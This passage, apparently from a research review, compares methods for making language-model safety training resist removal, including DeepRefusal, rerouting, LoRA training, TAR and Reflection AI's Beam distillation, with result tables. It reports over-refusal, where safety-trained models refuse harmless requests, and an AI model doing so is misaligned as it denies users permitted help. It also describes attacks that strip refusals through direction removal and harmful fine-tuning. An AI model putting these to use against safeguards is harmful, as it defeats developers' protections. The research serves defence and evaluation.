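| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2% | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6% | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 7.65 / 6.64 / 7.64 | 7.43 / 6.06 / 7.31 | 6.55 / 3.08 / 6.20 |

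LoRA gave most of the safety benefit with much less damage. The MMLU scores of 9.3% and 6.3% after full training are below the score of about 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so they do not mean that the models had forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Mixing 12,000 ordinary examples into full training prevented the collapse in MMLU scores, but attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was then 15.3%, hardly better than the original model's.

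The researchers explain LoRA's low cost by geometry. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the input directions to which a matrix responds most strongly. They put the eight strongest directions of the original matrix in V₀ and those of the update in V_Δ, and computed

$$\mathrm{Sim} = V_\Delta^\top V_0$$

Each entry is the cosine similarity between one direction from the update and one from the original matrix. The largest entries were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. An update that responds to different inputs than the original matrix does should interfere less with what the model already does. LoRA updates for finance and coding had higher similarities than the safety update and damaged general ability more, which fits this explanation.

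However, eight directions cover only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. A full-rank matrix responds to every input direction, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. Random directions in such a space would also have similarities well below 0.1. The evidence therefore shows that LoRA avoids the strongest directions of the original matrices, but it does not show that safety and capability occupy separate parts of the model.

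LoRA also does not determine how hard safety is to remove. Rerouting, ReFAT and DeepRefusal all use it, but the resulting models differ widely in how well they resist direction removal.

### Resistance to direction removal without a capability loss

The most direct test of the argument is to train the same model on the same data with and without a step that makes safety harder to remove. Xie and colleagues provide such a comparison. Their recovery-trained models and their DeepRefusal models used the same data, including harmful openings, but only DeepRefusal removed the refusal direction during training. Each cell gives the result for recovery training, then for DeepRefusal, and attack success is the higher of the two direction-removal results given earlier:

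| Model | Attack success under direction removal | MMLU | GSM8K | Conversation score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 → 0.4% | 63.8 → 63.6% | 72.1 → 72.4% | 6.28 → 5.94 | 20.0 → 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.6 → 36.9% | 45.8 → 46.8% | 21.8 → 21.8% | 4.63 → 4.71 | 43.0 → 21.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.4 → 1.3% | 50.6 → 50.9% | 28.4 → 32.5% | 4.53 → 4.63 | 28.5 → 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | own direction not tested | 57.7 → 58.1% | 39.8 → 41.0% | 5.40 → 5.65 | 36.0 → 8.5% |

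Direction removal became much less effective in the three models with full tests, while average scores on all three capability tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Only Llama-3-8B's conversation score fell noticeably. These results support the earlier explanation that DeepRefusal's losses relative to the original chat models come mostly from its training data. They are also good evidence against the claim that resistance must reduce capability, but they cover only direction removal, and Xie and colleagues did not test resistance to fine-tuning.

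Safety training can also reduce capability without making safety much harder to remove. In the same study, latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K accuracy but gave almost no protection against direction removal. In *Safety Tax*, plain training on short refusals badly damaged a model's reasoning, though it was not designed to make safety harder to remove.

One apparent example of a large capability loss from rerouting is probably a mistake. Xie and colleagues list scores of 58.82% on MMLU and 42.84% on GSM8K for the rerouted Llama-3-8B, compared with 63.82% and 75.44% for the original model. They suggest that the drop comes from rerouting's tendency to produce nonsense. But they list the same two scores for the rerouted Mistral-7B, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. Zou and colleagues found almost no change in Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy after rerouting. GSM8K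 accuracy also changed by less than two points in the other three models that Xie and colleagues tested.

### Training against fine-tuning

Resistance to fine-tuning has cost more. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard, then repeatedly fine-tunes a copy on harmful data and adjusts the original so that the next copy will stay safer. The objective is

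$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

attack(θ) gives the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low if the attacked model is still safe, and the second is low if the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well. Computing an exact gradient through the simulated attack would be difficult, so TAR calculates the gradient for the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights.

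The choice of safety loss affects how long the protection lasts during an attack. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's loss high, it stayed high for only the first few steps, and then the attacker recovered. When they instead trained the attacked model to stay uncertain about the next token, the protection lasted throughout the simulated attack.

The researchers used TAR to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct lose hazardous knowledge. They then tested the model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each subject. RMU, the earlier unlearning method, serves as a comparison:

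| Subject removed | Accuracy on other subjects: original / RMU / TAR | Hazardous questions after attacks: original / RMU / TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 / 65.8 / 54.7% | 70.5 / 64.9 / 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2 / 67.6 / 56.5% | 47.8 / 46.0 / 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 / 66.8 / 60.7% | 46.4 / 42.2 / 28.6% |

After the attacks, TAR's accuracy on hazardous questions was much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RMU.

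TAR was much less effective for refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, average attack success was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the conversation score before any attack from 8.1 to 6.3. Rerouting kept that score at 8.0 but had the highest attack success after fine-tuning, at 84.8%.

Even TAR's success with hazardous knowledge is in doubt. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested released models trained with TAR and with RepNoise, a method that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that these defenses were reported to resist. Shuffling the fine-tuning data differently could make either defense fail, as could small changes to the training software, training settings or wording of the test prompts.

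Qi, Wei and colleagues still see some use in such defenses, since they may make an attack harder. They recommend narrower claims, like a safe's rating that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also warn that a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects may not show whether it has lost the knowledge.

The evidence that TAR reduces capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects the model. The results also cannot show that resistance to fine-tuning requires a large loss of capability, because another method might achieve it with a smaller loss. Data filtering already does so for some kinds of knowledge.

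*TamperTest* (2026) tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete goal, because people who run an open model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

### Over-refusal as a separate cost

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Fail-closed alignment, for example, had a much larger effect on XSTest refusals than on general accuracy. Standard capability tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so they can easily miss this problem.

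Over-refusal in Llama-3-8B rose as DeepRefusal removed the refusal direction at more positions, which suggests that making safety harder to remove may increase over-refusal. But across the four models compared, over-refusal rose by nine points in Llama-3-8B and two in Gemma-7B, and fell by more than 20 points in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Coalson and Hong found much more over-refusal in their own DeepRefusal models, so the result depends on the model, data and test.

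Over-refusal and lost capability also need different remedies. A developer can often reduce over-refusal by training on harmless examples that look dangerous, as Yuan and colleagues did with DeRTa, but such examples would not restore mathematical ability that a model had lost. Averaging the two problems into one score would hide which one the developer needs to fix.

### Training safety and capability separately

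Developers can also train safety and capability in separate models and then combine them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach in an open model with 501 billion weights, far more than most models in this field. The company trained two "teachers" from the same checkpoint, one for coding, mathematics and science and the other for safety, accuracy and helpfulness.

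To combine them, Reflection AI fine-tuned a "student" model on data from both teachers, then had it write its own responses to new tasks. For each response, training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards those of one teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over tokens of } \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

Only the alignment teacher supervised safety tasks, and only the other teacher supervised mathematics and coding. Some tasks, such as following instructions, used both.

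The student kept nearly all of the first teacher's ability. It scored 81.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, compared with the teacher's 80.6%, and 90.0% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, compared with 90.2%. On DeepSWE, another coding test, the student scored 40.2%, compared with the teacher's 43.4%.

The balance between safety and over-refusal changed more. Reinforcement learning raised the alignment teacher's refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% relative to its level after supervised fine-tuning, but lowered its compliance rate on harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 4.4% and raised the compliance rate on harmless ones by 9.9%. If these relative changes compound, the student refused about 3.5% more harmful requests and complied with about 1.6% fewer harmless ones than the alignment teacher did after supervised fine-tuning.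 The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

These figures describe ordinary use and do not measure how hard Beam's safety is to remove, which matters because anyone can download its weights. Using separate teachers also does not guarantee that the student develops separate mechanisms, since it learns everything in one set of weights.

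Safety training may cause less over-refusal in larger models. In an earlier version of the project, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 to 501 billion parameters without changing its data or training method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the score for handling harmful requests safely fell by 3.1%. If this holds for other methods, experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters may overstate the over-refusal that safety training causes in the largest models.
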